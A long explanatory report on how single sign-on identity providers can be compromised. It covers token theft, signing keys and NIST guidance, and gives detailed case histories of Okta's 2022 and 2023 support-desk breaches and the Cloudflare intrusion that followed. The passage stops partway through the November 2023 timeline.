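# Identity and single sign-on providers as a route into many organizations

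## How single sign-on works and why one login system can open many organizations

Single sign-on (SSO) lets an employee log in once and then use many applications, such as email, payroll, the code repository and the customer database, without typing a password again. An identity provider checks who the user is and confirms their identity to each application. Many organizations rent their identity provider from a specialist vendor such as Okta, or use Entra ID, which Microsoft supplies with its office software.

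Each customer of such a vendor has a tenant, a separate area inside the shared service where the customer's own administrators decide who can log in and what they can access. Tenants are only partly separated, because the same vendor staff, support tools and signing systems serve many of them. An intruder who compromises one of these can sometimes reach customers who made no mistake. Since 2022, intruders have tried this and several variations, with very different results.

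Reports of these breaches often conflate exposure, entry and theft. Exposure means an intruder held something that would have opened an organization's systems, entry means the intruder used it, and theft means the intruder then took data. One failure at a vendor can expose thousands of customers while intruders enter only a few of them and take data from fewer still. A headline count of "affected" customers may refer to any of the three.

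### One login, step by step

Suppose an employee opens the company's expense application. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the general sequence of steps that follows. NIST (2026) issued the final version in September 2026.

The expense application holds no password for the employee. It redirects the browser to the company's identity provider, and the redirect identifies the application requesting the login. No secret has been sent yet, so an attacker has little to steal at this step. But employees get used to login pages appearing unprompted, and a good copy looks the same to them as the real page.

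The identity provider looks up the company's rules for the expense application and requests proof of identity, usually a password and, where the company requires multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second proof such as a code from a phone. A stolen password works until someone changes it. Attackers can also guess passwords. In password spraying, they try a few common passwords against many accounts, with too few attempts on each to trigger a lockout, and hope to find an account without MFA. A one-time code expires within about a minute, but a fake login page can pass the password and code to the real identity provider before then, giving the attacker the logged-in session. Phishing-resistant authentication stops this attack because the response from a hardware key or passkey works only for the real site.

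If the proof is valid, the identity provider issues a signed statement about the employee. Galluzzo and Regenscheid list what it must contain: the issuer, the user, the application it is meant for (its "audience"), the time of issue, the period during which it is valid, a unique identifier, the time of the user's last actual login, and a signature. The identity provider signs the statement with its secret token-signing key. Applications check the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to create signatures.

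An attacker who copies the statement as it passes through the browser can access one application as one user while the statement is valid. Even this may fail, because a careful application records the statement's unique identifier and rejects any repeat. Copying the token-signing key gives an attacker far more access, because they can create new statements for any user, with any login time, and skip the password and MFA steps. The attackers in the 2020 SolarWinds breach used forged statements like these to get past MFA.

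A stolen key stays useful until the identity provider retires it and applications stop accepting it. The 2025 draft recommended replacing a key within 30 days if it serves several tenants, within three months if it serves one, and within a year if the system is on an organization's own premises. The final text is looser for some of these. According to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, it calls for new keys at least every 90 days on high-impact systems, those whose failure would do the most harm, and within a year on others. Routine replacement mainly defends against thefts that nobody has noticed. These may be common, since Galluzzo said in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect because the forgeries look legitimate.

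The browser sends the statement back to the expense application, which should check the signature, issuer, audience and time before it lets anyone in. If one of these checks is missing, an attacker may be able to use a genuine statement, or a key from a less protected environment, where it should not be accepted. Expiry dates help little because the flaw remains until someone fixes the software. Mascellino reported that the final guide requires any access control that receives a token without an audience field to reject it.

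Last, the application starts a session and leaves a session token in the browser, which is data that lets the browser continue without another login. The identity provider also leaves its own session token. When the employee opens payroll ten minutes later, payroll redirects the browser to the identity provider, which finds its token there and issues a fresh statement without a prompt. A thief who steals the identity provider's token can therefore open everything the employee uses, rather than just the expense application.

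### Why a stolen session sidesteps MFA

MFA protects the login itself. After that, the session token replaces both the password and the second factor, and many applications treat whoever presents it as the user. An attacker who copies the token to another machine does not need to defeat MFA, even if the employee used a hardware key, because the employee has already passed MFA and nothing prompts for it again. Malware on a laptop can copy session tokens, and so can the kind of relaying login page described above. HAR files, which are recordings of browser traffic that support staff request when diagnosing a fault, can also contain live session tokens.

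How long the copy works depends on each organization's settings. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that identity tokens, and the access tokens that programs present when they request data, last no more than an hour, and the final guide keeps that figure. But many systems also issue refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. A human user's refresh tokens can last until the organization next requires a full login. The original signed statement is also valid for a limited time, but that limits only when a session may start, not when it must end. A company could therefore follow the one-hour recommendation and still have sessions that last all day.

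Ending a stolen session early is difficult. In a stateful design, applications look up each session on a central server, and an administrator can end it there. Large systems have tended to avoid this design for speed, and it rarely works between organizations. They use a stateless design instead, in which the signed token carries everything the application needs to accept it without contacting another system. This makes the token hard to revoke. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe revoking every access token of one user as "extremely complicated if not technically impossible". Short token lifetimes reduce the problem by limiting how long a stolen token works.

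Device-bound session credentials are a more direct remedy because they tie the token to one device. The browser must also prove that it holds a key locked inside the employee's computer, so a copied token should fail anywhere else. Galluzzo and Regenscheid class this as an emerging technology, and it does not stop malware that works from the employee's own computer. The guidance is voluntary, as Mascellino noted, so a customer cannot assume that its applications follow the one-hour limit or tie tokens to devices.

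### Programs that get access without a person

Most of these logins rely on three standards. SAML, the oldest, carries signed statements called assertions to web applications. OAuth 2.0 lets a program obtain limited permission to read or change data, but it doesn't establish who the user is. OpenID Connect adds that function, and the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* defines it as an identity layer on top of OAuth. Galluzzo and Regenscheid regard SAML as secure and proven but prefer OpenID Connect with OAuth for newer systems, because SAML works poorly with mobile apps and with programs that call other programs. Many organizations use a mixture because they still have old applications to support.

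An OAuth application is a program registered with an identity provider and granted its own permissions. For example, an administrator might approve a scheduling tool once, on behalf of the whole company, to read every employee's calendar. From then on, the tool proves its identity with an application credential, either a secret or a certificate, and receives access tokens in return. No employee logs in, so there is no MFA check.

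A service account, which is an account that software uses, often without a second login step, can give an attacker much the same access. In one example from Galluzzo and Regenscheid, a service account receives an access token and uses it to download data from a cloud service for another machine. Software can't read a code off a phone, so defenders have to rely on circumstantial evidence: whether the request comes from a registered machine and an approved network, whether it fits the usual pattern, and whether the machine can prove that it holds a particular key.

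These credentials are attractive to attackers because they work until someone replaces them, and people have little reason to do that when a program has run for years without trouble. They also tend to give too much access. NIST has described API keys and static bearer tokens, which are fixed secrets that work for whoever holds them, as notorious for this. The same concern now extends to AI agents, which increasingly use signed tokens to reach data. Mascellino reported that the final guide covers those tokens but leaves the wider risks of agents' access to guidelines that NIST and its co-author, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), are still developing.

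### The case for one login system

Organizations put so much behind a single login, despite these risks, because the alternative is worse. A company with fifty applications and no SSO has fifty sets of passwords, and when someone leaves, an administrator has to remember to disable all fifty accounts. With an identity provider, the administrator disables one account, and the former employee can't start new sessions in any application behind it. Access does not always end immediately, because open sessions may continue until they expire, and a former employee who knew the password to a service account still knows it.

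The second benefit is that a company can set access and authentication policies in one place. For example, it can require hardware keys at the identity provider, and the requirement then covers applications that have no MFA of their own. Galluzzo and Regenscheid list this central control as a substantial benefit of these systems, along with more consistent security and fewer interruptions for staff. They do not measure these benefits, but their reasoning seems sound. They also consider tokens, or something like them, almost unavoidable because modern organizations run so many applications.

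An identity provider can also record each login it handles, which gives investigators a single place to start. In many real compromises of tokens, Galluzzo and Regenscheid write, the only ways to detect the compromise were to monitor account activity and closely read the cloud provider's log data. That would have been much harder with fifty separate logs, some of them missing. However, a statement forged with a stolen key never passes through the identity provider, so the provider may have no record of a matching login, and investigators have to find the gap by comparing its log with the application's.

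So centralizing logins removes many small weaknesses and creates a few large ones. How large depends on where the failure occurs.

### Four places where trust can fail

| Place | What it includes | Customers that one failure can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's supporting systems | Help desk, sales tools and other software outside the login path | Those whose files or records the system holds |
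| The vendor's core | Token-signing keys and the software that checks tokens | Every tenant that the key or check covers, up to all of them |
| A third-party application | An OAuth application that many tenants have approved | Every tenant that approved it |
| One customer's own accounts | Accounts of employees and administrators, and service accounts | One, plus any organizations that it serves |

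A vendor's supporting systems play no part in logins, so an intruder there cannot forge them, but can steal data that customers have handed over. A sales tool may hold names and email addresses for the entire customer list, which help an attacker write convincing phishing messages but don't give access to any accounts. A help desk may hold a few hundred uploaded files, some containing live session tokens that can each give an attacker access to one customer. A breach of these systems therefore tends to expose many customers to limited harm and a few to serious harm. Okta's support desk, which intruders reached in 2022 and again in 2023, is the standard example.

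How many customers an attacker can reach through the vendor's core systems depends on how those systems are designed. A stolen token-signing key compromises one customer if every tenant has its own key, but may compromise all the tenants that share it. If a check is missing, the key can also work in environments where it was never supposed to, as happened with the signing key stolen from Microsoft. Galluzzo and Regenscheid therefore want each key to work only at the lowest reasonable level, such as a single tenant or customer.

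The core also includes any intermediary that handles logins for others. Some applications do not deal with each customer's identity provider directly. Instead, an intermediary accepts the provider's statement and issues a new one, and the application treats the intermediary as the identity provider, whichever product the customer has bought. NIST's *Common Federation Requirements* call this intermediary a federation proxy and point out that an attacker who compromises it can get users' information without attacking the identity provider or the application, because all of that information flows through the proxy.

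Third-party applications are easier to overlook, because the identity vendor may have done nothing wrong. A supplier of backup or IT management software registers one OAuth application, and hundreds of organizations approve it. If the supplier uses a single application credential for all of them, anyone who copies it can enter every tenant that approved the application, within the permissions each one granted. Even strong MFA on the customer's side does not prevent this. The ConnectWise application that attackers used against Microsoft 365 customers in October 2026 was a third-party application of this kind.

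Ordinary attacks target the customer's own accounts. Attackers guess a password, talk an employee through a fake login by phone, or get a help desk to reset MFA for the wrong person. Each success opens one organization, though potentially every application behind its login. The attack can look bigger if that organization is a supplier with access to its clients' systems. It can also look bigger if the attackers repeat the same call at a hundred companies that use the same identity vendor, because a hundred separate breaches may then resemble a single breach of the vendor. The distinction affects who can fix the problem. According to the summary of the final guide in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026), the provider is responsible for securing the identity provider and its signing keys, while customers have to configure the service, manage access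 policies and review permissions.

An intrusion can spread from a vendor to its customers. A session token copied from a vendor's help desk is useless until somebody uses it in a customer's tenant. The harm then depends partly on the customer: whether the session is still live, what the account can reach, and whether anyone replaces every credential the intruder might have seen.

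## Okta's support desk, breached in 2022 and 2023

On March 22, 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ published screenshots taken inside Okta's customer support tools, including one called SuperUser. The screenshots came from an intrusion in January. Okta had noticed and stopped part of it at the time but hadn't told any customers.

### A contractor's workstation

Okta hires other companies to handle some support requests. One was Sykes, which the outsourcing company Sitel had bought in September 2021. In a March 2022 timeline, Okta (2022) traced its involvement to 23:18 UTC on January 20, when it received an alert that someone in a new location had added a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account. The engineer did not accept the MFA prompt that followed, so the attempt to get into the account failed. Within 70 minutes of the alert, Okta's service desk had ended the engineer's sessions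 and suspended the account.

Okta passed what it knew to Sitel, which hired a forensic firm. Okta believed it had prevented an account takeover. But the intruder also had remote control of a Sitel support engineer's computer, where the engineer had already passed MFA and logged in to Okta. Okta later compared this to a stranger sitting down at a laptop left open in a coffee shop.

The forensic firm worked until the end of February. Okta received a summary of its findings on March 17, without the screenshots, and the full report on March 22, nine hours after Lapsus$ went public. Okta's chief security officer gave the first public explanation three hours before the full report arrived. *Official Okta Statement on LAPSUS$ Claims* (Bradbury, 2022) described an attempt to compromise a contractor's account, which the contractor had investigated and contained. That was true of the account, but Okta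 did not yet know what had happened on the workstation.

Later that week, Okta conceded in its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022) that it had made an error. It had not recognized the risk to customers in January, and it should have pressed Sitel harder for information and moved faster once it had the summary.

### Why 366 customers became two

Okta initially identified 366 potentially affected customers, about 2.5% of the total. Its staff reviewed more than 125,000 log entries and counted every tenant that any Sitel employee had opened in SuperUser between January 16 and 21, the five days in which the intruder had access to Sitel's systems. Much of that activity was engineers answering support requests, but Okta could not yet separate their actions from the intruder's, so it notified all 366 customers.

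Okta said that at most 366 customers were potentially affected, but The Record's *Okta says two customers breached during January security incident* dropped that qualification when it reported that Okta had initially said 366 customers "were affected".

In April, after its own forensic firm had reviewed the evidence, Okta (2022) reported that the intruder had entered two customers' tenants. The intruder controlled one workstation for 25 consecutive minutes on January 21, opened those tenants in SuperUser, and viewed limited information in other applications, such as Slack and Jira, which Okta uses for chat and for tracking tasks. They changed no settings, reset no passwords or MFA, and did not log in directly to any Okta account. Okta had suspended the Sitel engineer's account at 00:28 UTC that day, which may have ended the session, although Okta does not say so in its final post.

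The first figure covers everything that all of a contractor's staff did in five days, while the second covers what one intruder did from one machine in 25 minutes. The lower figure depends on a firm that Okta chose and did not name in the post. But Okta gave the 366 customers the firm's report and the SuperUser logs for their own tenants, so they could check the figure.

The support tool also limited what an intruder could do. A support engineer could trigger a password or MFA reset for a customer's user but could not choose the new password, create users or download customer databases. Okta pointed out that an attacker would also have needed access to the user's mailbox to benefit from a reset. This made an attack harder but still possible, since stolen mailboxes are fairly common. Okta said the intruder was unable to "successfully perform" such actions, which leaves open whether they tried.

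Okta ended its contract with Sitel and promised to manage every device that contractors used to reach its support tools, to restrict what an engineer could see in SuperUser, and to audit its contractors more closely. It announced in October 2022 that it had finished this work (Okta, 2022). Nearly all of these changes dealt with contractors, but the next intruder used the credentials of Okta's own support system, probably obtained through an Okta employee.

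### A password in a personal Google account

Okta's customers use a support case system to report problems and upload files. Okta's first public notice of the second breach, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury, 2023), stressed that this system is separate from the service that handles customers' logins. The intruder did not breach the login service, and the risk to customers came from the files they had uploaded.

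The fullest account is Okta's report of November 3, 2023, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023). According to the report, an intruder had access to the case system from September 28 to October 17 through a service account that could view and update support cases. An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on an Okta-managed laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved in that profile. Okta thinks the intruder most likely got them by compromising the employee's personal Google account or personal device.

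After the 2022 breach, Okta moved contractors onto devices it controlled. Okta also controlled this laptop, but Chrome could still copy a work password to an account outside the company's control.

The service account was also poorly protected. Okta could not have put MFA on it, but the technology reporter Dan Goodin, quoted on Brian Krebs's news site KrebsOnSecurity (2023), argued that Okta should have regularly replaced the account's credentials and limited which internet addresses could connect to it. An address restriction would probably have made the stolen password useless from the intruder's own machines.

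The intruder opened files belonging to 134 customers. Some were HAR files, and some of those contained live session tokens. The intruder used these tokens to take over Okta sessions at five customers.

### Eighteen days from the first warning

The first warning came from 1Password, a password manager company that uses Okta for its employees' applications. Early on September 29, a member of its IT team received an email about a report on the company's Okta administrators that the employee had not requested. 1Password alerted Okta's support team the same day. Okta's security team opened an investigation, suspected malware or phishing at 1Password, and met with the company every day through October 2.

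1Password also suspected a compromise on its own side. Its *Security Incident report* (2023) traced the intrusion to a session recorded in a HAR file, which an IT employee had recently made at the request of Okta's support team. The employee had uploaded the file over a hotel's wireless network, but 1Password ruled out interception because the connection was encrypted. Okta's support portal logs showed that the support engineer had opened the file only after the attack. 1Password downloaded the file from the support case as a test and confirmed that the logs recorded the download. That left malware on the employee's laptop as the leading theory, although a scan had found nothing and the employee's other accounts showed nothing unusual.

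On October 2, BeyondTrust, a company that sells software for protecting administrator accounts, reported a similar attack. One of its administrators had just uploaded a HAR file, again at Okta's request. By the next day, BeyondTrust (2023) had ruled out its own systems as the source. It concluded that the intruder was probably inside Okta's support organization and asked Okta's support staff to tell the security team.

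Within four days, two unrelated companies had reported hijacked administrator sessions, each after sending a HAR file to Okta's support desk. Okta's deputy chief information security officer, Charlotte Wylie, later told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that the company initially did not believe BeyondTrust's alert resulted from a breach in its own systems. Misleading logs explain part of the delay, but Okta should have doubted them sooner, given that two customers' sessions had leaked from the same kind of file.

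Okta's security staff met BeyondTrust on October 11, and BeyondTrust asked for records of who had accessed its support case. A third customer reported suspicious activity on October 12. On Friday, October 13, BeyondTrust received the records, found discrepancies in them, and repeated its warning. It also gave Okta an IP address that the intruder had used. On Monday, October 16, Okta searched its support logs for that address and found the service account.

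The search for the intruder's address worked because it returned two types of event, while Okta's earlier method had found only one. When someone opens a file from within a support case, the case system records an event tied to that file. The intruder instead went straight to a tab that lists files, and the system recorded this as a different type of event with a different record number. Okta's investigators had started from the support cases and examined the logs linked to them, so they saw only the first type. They missed the downloads for 14 days, even though Okta held the logs that recorded them. 1Password's test had the same weakness because its staff downloaded the file from the case, not from the tab.

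On October 17, Okta disabled the account, ended its sessions and copied the files the intruder had opened. It also revoked the session tokens it found in them. The next day it discovered that the logs it had used were missing the last hours of the intrusion because those entries had arrived late. Okta searched again and found more files and more tokens to revoke. On October 19 it identified the last of the five customers, Cloudflare, and told all customers with a registered security contact whether the breach had affected them. It published a notice on October 20.

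Most of the five customers detected the trouble themselves. Three had reported it before Okta found the account. According to ITPro's *Everything we know so far about Okta's data breach*, Cloudflare also contacted Okta before Okta contacted it. Okta may have been the first to warn the remaining customer, the fourth in Okta's timeline.

ITPro quoted a critic who argued that the breach came to light only because the intruder had chosen top-tier organizations that could catch it. That seems right about how Okta learned of the breach, but it applies less to the final count of five, because after October 17 Okta had the files and could look for attempts to use their contents against customers' tenants.

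### What stopped the intruder at 1Password and BeyondTrust

The intruder entered 1Password's Okta tenant with administrator privileges. They tried to open the IT employee's application dashboard, but Okta blocked them. They then altered and activated a connection that let the tenant accept logins from Google, and requested the list of administrators.

The Google connection was the main danger because a tenant can be set up to trust a second identity provider, which then authenticates users in its place. Whoever controls the second provider can log in as other people without knowing their passwords. Okta's support team told 1Password that the activity resembled a known campaign in which attackers used this method. The intruder returned on October 2 and tried to log in through the Google connection, but 1Password had removed it over the weekend. 1Password could not tell whether the intruder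 had a Google account that would have completed the login.

1Password's defence therefore depended heavily on one automatic email and an employee who took it seriously. The intruder had also viewed other data, such as lists of groups, without leaving entries in the logs available to 1Password. Had they not requested the administrator list, they might have gone unnoticed all weekend. Afterwards 1Password shortened administrators' sessions, tightened its MFA rules, cut the number of top-level administrators and added alerts. Canahuati (2023), in *Okta Support System incident and 1Password*, reported that the intruder had reached no user data and no other sensitive systems. The company later confirmed that its Google environment was also unaffected.

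BeyondTrust had stricter settings. Its administrators logged in with phishing-resistant authentication, and it had added a policy to Okta's defaults that allowed access to the administrator console only from a company-managed device running Okta's authentication app. Within 30 minutes of the upload, someone using an IP address in Malaysia tried the stolen session. Okta accepted the session because the token was genuine, but the device policy kept the intruder out of the console. The main dashboard required MFA, which also stopped them.

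The intruder then switched to Okta's programming interface (API), which lets software perform the same administrative actions without the console. The session token worked there too, and BeyondTrust found that it could not apply its console policy to the API. The intruder created a user account named like BeyondTrust's real service accounts so that it might go unnoticed. BeyondTrust's monitoring flagged the account, and staff disabled it before anyone used it.

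BeyondTrust sells the monitoring product that it credits with the detection, so its report is partly an advertisement. However, the report's dates largely match Okta's, and the company openly describes how far the intruder got. The hardware-backed login also let investigators rule out a fake login page as the source of the token, so they turned to the HAR file sooner.

The two accounts show how much a customer's own settings mattered after the session token was stolen. The intruder could use the administrator portal at 1Password, while a single non-default rule blocked access to it at BeyondTrust. Neither company's settings made the stolen session useless, so someone at each still had to notice the intruder and act.

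### The November revision

On November 29, 2023, Okta announced that the intruder had taken more than it had previously reported. The Record quoted Bradbury as saying that the intruder had run and downloaded a report containing the names and email addresses of all users of the customer support system. Okta had missed this in its first analysis. Its staff found the error when they reviewed the intruder's actions and manually recreated the reports the intruder had run, according to CS Hub's *IOTW*.

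The report covered customers of Okta's two main product lines. It left out Auth0, an Okta product with its own case system, and US government customers in two high-security environments, who have a separate support system. It had 15 fields for each user, most of them blank. Both CS Hub and iTnews' *Okta's data breach bigger than first thought* quoted Okta as saying that the report held only a name and an email address for 99.6% of users. KrebsOnSecurity reported nearly 97%, but 99.6% is more likely because the other two outlets quoted Okta directly. For the remaining users, the report could also include details such as a phone number, job role or date of last password change. It contained no passwords or session tokens.

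Axios' *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023) presented the change as a correction to the number of customers affected. The correction was serious because Okta had told customers in October that anyone it had not contacted had nothing to worry about. But 134 was still the correct number of customers whose files the intruder had opened. The intruder had taken contact details from the larger group.

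The contact details had some value to an attacker because many of the users administer Okta for their companies. Duo reported that they also sign in to the support system with the same accounts they use in their own Okta tenants, so an attacker who tricks one of them with a fake support message could gain an administrator's account. The list would also help callers who talk employees into giving up logins by phone. About 6% of Okta's customers, or more than 1,000, had administrators without MFA, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Bradbury said Okta had no evidence of anyone exploiting the list.

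Okta had by then hired an outside firm, Stroz Friedberg, to check its work. Okta's notice closing the investigation said the firm had found no evidence of malicious activity beyond what Okta had already determined. This confirmation matters because Okta had revised its own account once, but outsiders can't examine the firm's report. Okta's chief executive, Todd McKinnon, had promised to share it "with customers and publicly", according to the transcript *Q3 2024 Okta Inc Earnings Call* (Refinitiv, 2023). The closing notice offered it to customers and partners.

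### How far the intruder reached

Okta had over 18,800 customers on the day of the revision, according to its *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing with the US securities regulator. For 2022, Okta's own figures (366 customers, or about 2.5% of the total) imply about 14,600 customers.

| Breach | What the figure counts | Customers | Share of all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Tenants that any Sitel employee opened in five days | 366 | About 2.5% |
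| 2022 | Tenants that the intruder opened | 2 | About 0.01% |
| 2023 | Customers whose support users' contact details the intruder took | Nearly all | Nearly 100% |
| 2023 | Customers whose files the intruder opened | 134 | About 0.7% |
| 2023 | Customers whose sessions the intruder hijacked | 5 | About 0.03% |

In 2023, the intruder opened the files of about one customer in 140 and entered the tenants of about one in 3,800. The support desk gave access to some data on almost every customer, but very little of it could be used to enter a tenant. A customer was at serious risk only if it had uploaded a HAR file without removing the session token and the intruder got the token while it still worked.

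The intruder could also have opened the files of more than 134 customers. The service account had permission to view support cases, and nothing in Okta's description of the breach suggests that it was limited to those customers' cases. The intruder may have picked those files or run out of time.

Several things could explain why only five of the 134 customers had sessions hijacked. Only some of the files were HAR files, and tokens in older ones would have expired. The intruder may also have tried more than five customers. BeyondTrust saw no failed attempts to reuse its stolen session after it expired, but warned that Okta's logs may not record such attempts. If so, the five are the customers where a token worked, and attempts on others could have left little trace.

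The intruder seems to have chosen targets deliberately. The three customers that have identified themselves are a password manager, a vendor of security software for administrator accounts, and Cloudflare, which provides network and security services to a large number of websites. Access to any of them might open a way into many other organizations. The attack on BeyondTrust began so soon after the upload that the intruder was probably watching for new files. Wylie told KrebsOnSecurity that this was a known intruder, which Okta believed had targeted the company and its customers before.

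But three companies are a small and biased sample, because security companies are more likely than others to notice an intrusion and publish a report on it. The other two customers have not come forward, and Okta has not named them. Testing the idea properly would require knowing which of the 134 customers had live administrator tokens in their files and whether the intruder passed over the less useful ones.

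### What Okta changed

By November 3, Okta had completed four remedies. It disabled the service account, blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops, and added monitoring to the case system. It also introduced a product feature that requires administrators to log in again if their session appears on a different network.

Okta recognizes the network by its autonomous system number, which identifies the operator behind an internet address, such as a home internet provider or a hosting company. An administrator who moves around an office keeps the session, but someone who copies the token to a rented server in another country does not. This would probably have stopped both documented attacks, since the intruder reached 1Password through a hosting company's server and BeyondTrust through an address linked to an anonymizing service. With only a session token, they could not have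 passed the new MFA prompt.

An attacker may still be able to get around it by connecting through the same internet provider as the administrator, which is easier with services that route traffic through ordinary homes. Like device-bound credentials, it also doesn't protect against malware on the administrator's own computer. Okta has since offered a stricter version that ends the session if the exact internet address changes, but this causes more interruptions for people who travel or switch networks.

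In 2023 customers had to turn on session binding for administrators themselves, which limited its value because the customers who need it most are often the least likely to change a default. A white paper last updated in May 2026 describes it as on by default (Okta, 2026). Okta checks API requests as well as web requests, which should close much of the gap that BeyondTrust found. For ordinary employees, a form of single sign-on tied to the device was still in early access.

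Several other changes since then address particular steps of the 2023 attack:

- Customers can require a fresh MFA check before an administrator takes a high-impact action, so that a stolen session alone is not enough.
- They can grant administrator roles only for the time someone needs them, which leaves fewer powerful sessions to steal.
- They can block traffic from anonymizing services, which the intruder used for most of the addresses that Okta published.
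- Okta now has a tool that finds service accounts inside the cloud applications it uses and helps its staff replace their passwords.
- It has expanded the logs that it collects from those applications, and outside experts have assessed its help center.
- It has changed how customers' administrators get access to the help center and how long the system keeps data.

Okta's internal changes may matter more than the product features, because they address the conditions that let the intruder in. McKinnon told investors in November 2023 that Okta had put significant resources into securing its product over the years and now had to do more to secure the applications, hardware and vendors it used itself. That is a fair diagnosis of both breaches, since in each the intruder got in through the support operation rather than the login service.

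It is harder to judge how well the changes work. The white paper is a vendor's list of its own achievements. It gives release dates, but for most of the optional features it does not show how many customers have turned them on. Okta had also declared its 2022 plan complete a year before the second breach. The company still expects attacks. Its annual report for 2026, excerpted in Board Cybersecurity's *Okta, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026), describes it as "a particularly attractive target".

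In October 2023, Okta advised customers to remove tokens and passwords from HAR files before sharing them. This is sound advice, but it relies on a busy administrator to clean a technical file while dealing with a support problem. Even BeyondTrust and 1Password, which sell security products, had sent files with live tokens.

Few customers left Okta after the breach, perhaps partly because switching identity providers means reconnecting every application behind the login. Okta's shares fell 11% after the first news, and the company delayed most of its new products by about 90 days to concentrate on security. Two quarters later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Okta's chief financial officer was struggling to find measurable evidence that the breach had affected the business. By May 2026, Okta had nearly 20,000 customers, more than before the breach.

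## The intrusion into Cloudflare in November 2023

Cloudflare was one of the five customers whose sessions the intruder hijacked in the 2023 breach of Okta's support desk. Cloudflare discovered the attack on October 18 and declared it contained two days later. But the attack had exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials, and it failed to replace four of them. In November an intruder used those four to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug tracker and source code, and went unnoticed for nine days.

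### A stolen session on October 18

On October 16, an IT administrator at Cloudflare uploaded a HAR file to an Okta support ticket. The intruder opened it the same day, according to *Okta compromise (and HAR sanitizer for all) special edition* (Tomé and Zaman, 2023), a Cloudflare broadcast in which the company's incident response manager, Sourov Zaman, described the case. Two days later the intruder used the session token in the file to enter Cloudflare's Okta tenant with administrator rights.

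Two alerts, minutes apart, revealed the intruder. One showed an IT administrator turning off MFA for another administrator, and the other reported a lockout in the company's password manager. Cloudflare's staff connected the two, identified the accounts the intruder was using and cut off access the same day.

At first they could not explain how the intruder got in. Employees log in with hardware keys, so a stolen password would have been useless. A forensic search of the computers involved found no malware that could have copied a session. By that evening Zaman suspected Okta, as BeyondTrust had two weeks earlier for similar reasons. Okta's security chief confirmed the suspicion on a call the next morning.

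According to the dates Bradbury gives, Cloudflare's token still worked a day after Okta revoked the tokens it knew about. The file was therefore probably among those Okta missed because its logs were delayed. If so, the delay gave the intruder time to get into one more customer's systems.

Cloudflare published its first account, *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, on October 20. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) reported that the intruder had compromised two employee accounts in the Okta tenant but had not reached customer data or the production network. They also said Cloudflare had stopped the attack before the intruder could establish a lasting way back in. They mentioned no stolen credentials apart from the session token.

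Afterwards Cloudflare sensibly responded to the stolen session by shortening its login sessions and releasing a free tool that strips secrets from HAR files before people share them. However, the intruder returned using credentials belonging to software, which shorter employee sessions did not affect.

### Four credentials that staff believed unused

Cloudflare disclosed the November intrusion on February 1, 2024. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, reports that the October attack had leaked thousands of credentials. Cloudflare had meant to replace them all, but it missed one service token (a fixed secret that a program presents to gain access) and three service accounts.

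| Credential | What it opened | What the intruder did there |
|---|---|---|
| Token for Moveworks, an AI service | Remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian server, which ran the wiki, bug tracker and code storage | Got through the gateway in front of the server |
| Account for Smartsheet, a collaboration service | The bug tracker, with administrator rights | Read tickets and wiki pages, created a user account and installed software |
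| Account for Bitbucket, Atlassian's code storage product | Cloudflare's source code | Viewed and copied code |
| Account for an Amazon cloud environment | The systems behind Cloudflare's app marketplace | Entered, but found no route to customer data or the main network |

Staff left these four credentials in place because they believed that nothing used them. According to TechTarget's *Cloudflare discloses breach related to stolen Okta data*, it was unclear why they believed this, and Cloudflare had not answered TechTarget's questions by publication. This is an odd reason to keep a credential, since replacing one that is in use can break a service, but deleting an unused one should do no harm. Perhaps staff thought that an unused account was of no value to an attacker, but an attacker can still log in to an account that its owner no longer needs.

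Two weeks before the intruder returned, Cloudflare's incident response manager, Zaman, explained in the October 31 broadcast (Tomé and Zaman) that replacing a service credential can take the service down, so staff check first. They also had to work out which applications relied on each credential, a task Cloudflare wanted to automate. So the company could replace many credentials quickly but had no reliable way to tell whether it had replaced them all. It missed four out of thousands, or at most 0.2%, which was enough to let the intruder return.

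### How the credentials leaked

Cloudflare has said that the intruder obtained the credentials through the Okta compromise, but it has not said in its published accounts where they were stored or how the intruder copied them. Prince and colleagues wrote only that someone had gained access to "a set of credentials" through a compromise of Okta's systems. A reader could take this to mean that Okta had been holding them.

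That seems unlikely for most of them, because a single HAR file could contain a few tokens but hardly thousands of logins for software. The password manager is a more likely source. It had raised one of the two alerts on October 18, and Zaman said in the broadcast that the affected employees' password manager "might have been touched" and that Cloudflare had replaced many credentials as a precaution.

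The intruder probably stole one session from Okta's support desk, used it to take over administrators' accounts, and reached a store of passwords through them. Cloudflare has not confirmed this. If it is right, Okta's breach exposed only one session token, and the intruder got the other credentials from Cloudflare's own systems. An administrator's session is dangerous because it can lead to credentials that keep working long after the session has ended.

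In its defence, Okta told TechTarget that the November intrusion was not a new Okta incident and that it had advised customers to replace credentials on October 19. Okta also noted, according to The Stack, that the intruder started on Cloudflare's systems almost a month after that advice. Cloudflare doesn't dispute that it failed to replace them all, and it cleared Atlassian, Amazon, Moveworks and Smartsheet of any error. The intrusion depended on both companies' failures, since the credentials leaked through Okta's breach in October and would have been worthless by November if Cloudflare had replaced them all.

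### November 14 to 24

The intruder began testing the credentials on the morning of November 14, 27 days after the first attack. They failed to log in to Cloudflare's Okta tenant and the Cloudflare dashboard, but got into the Amazon environment behind the app marketplace.

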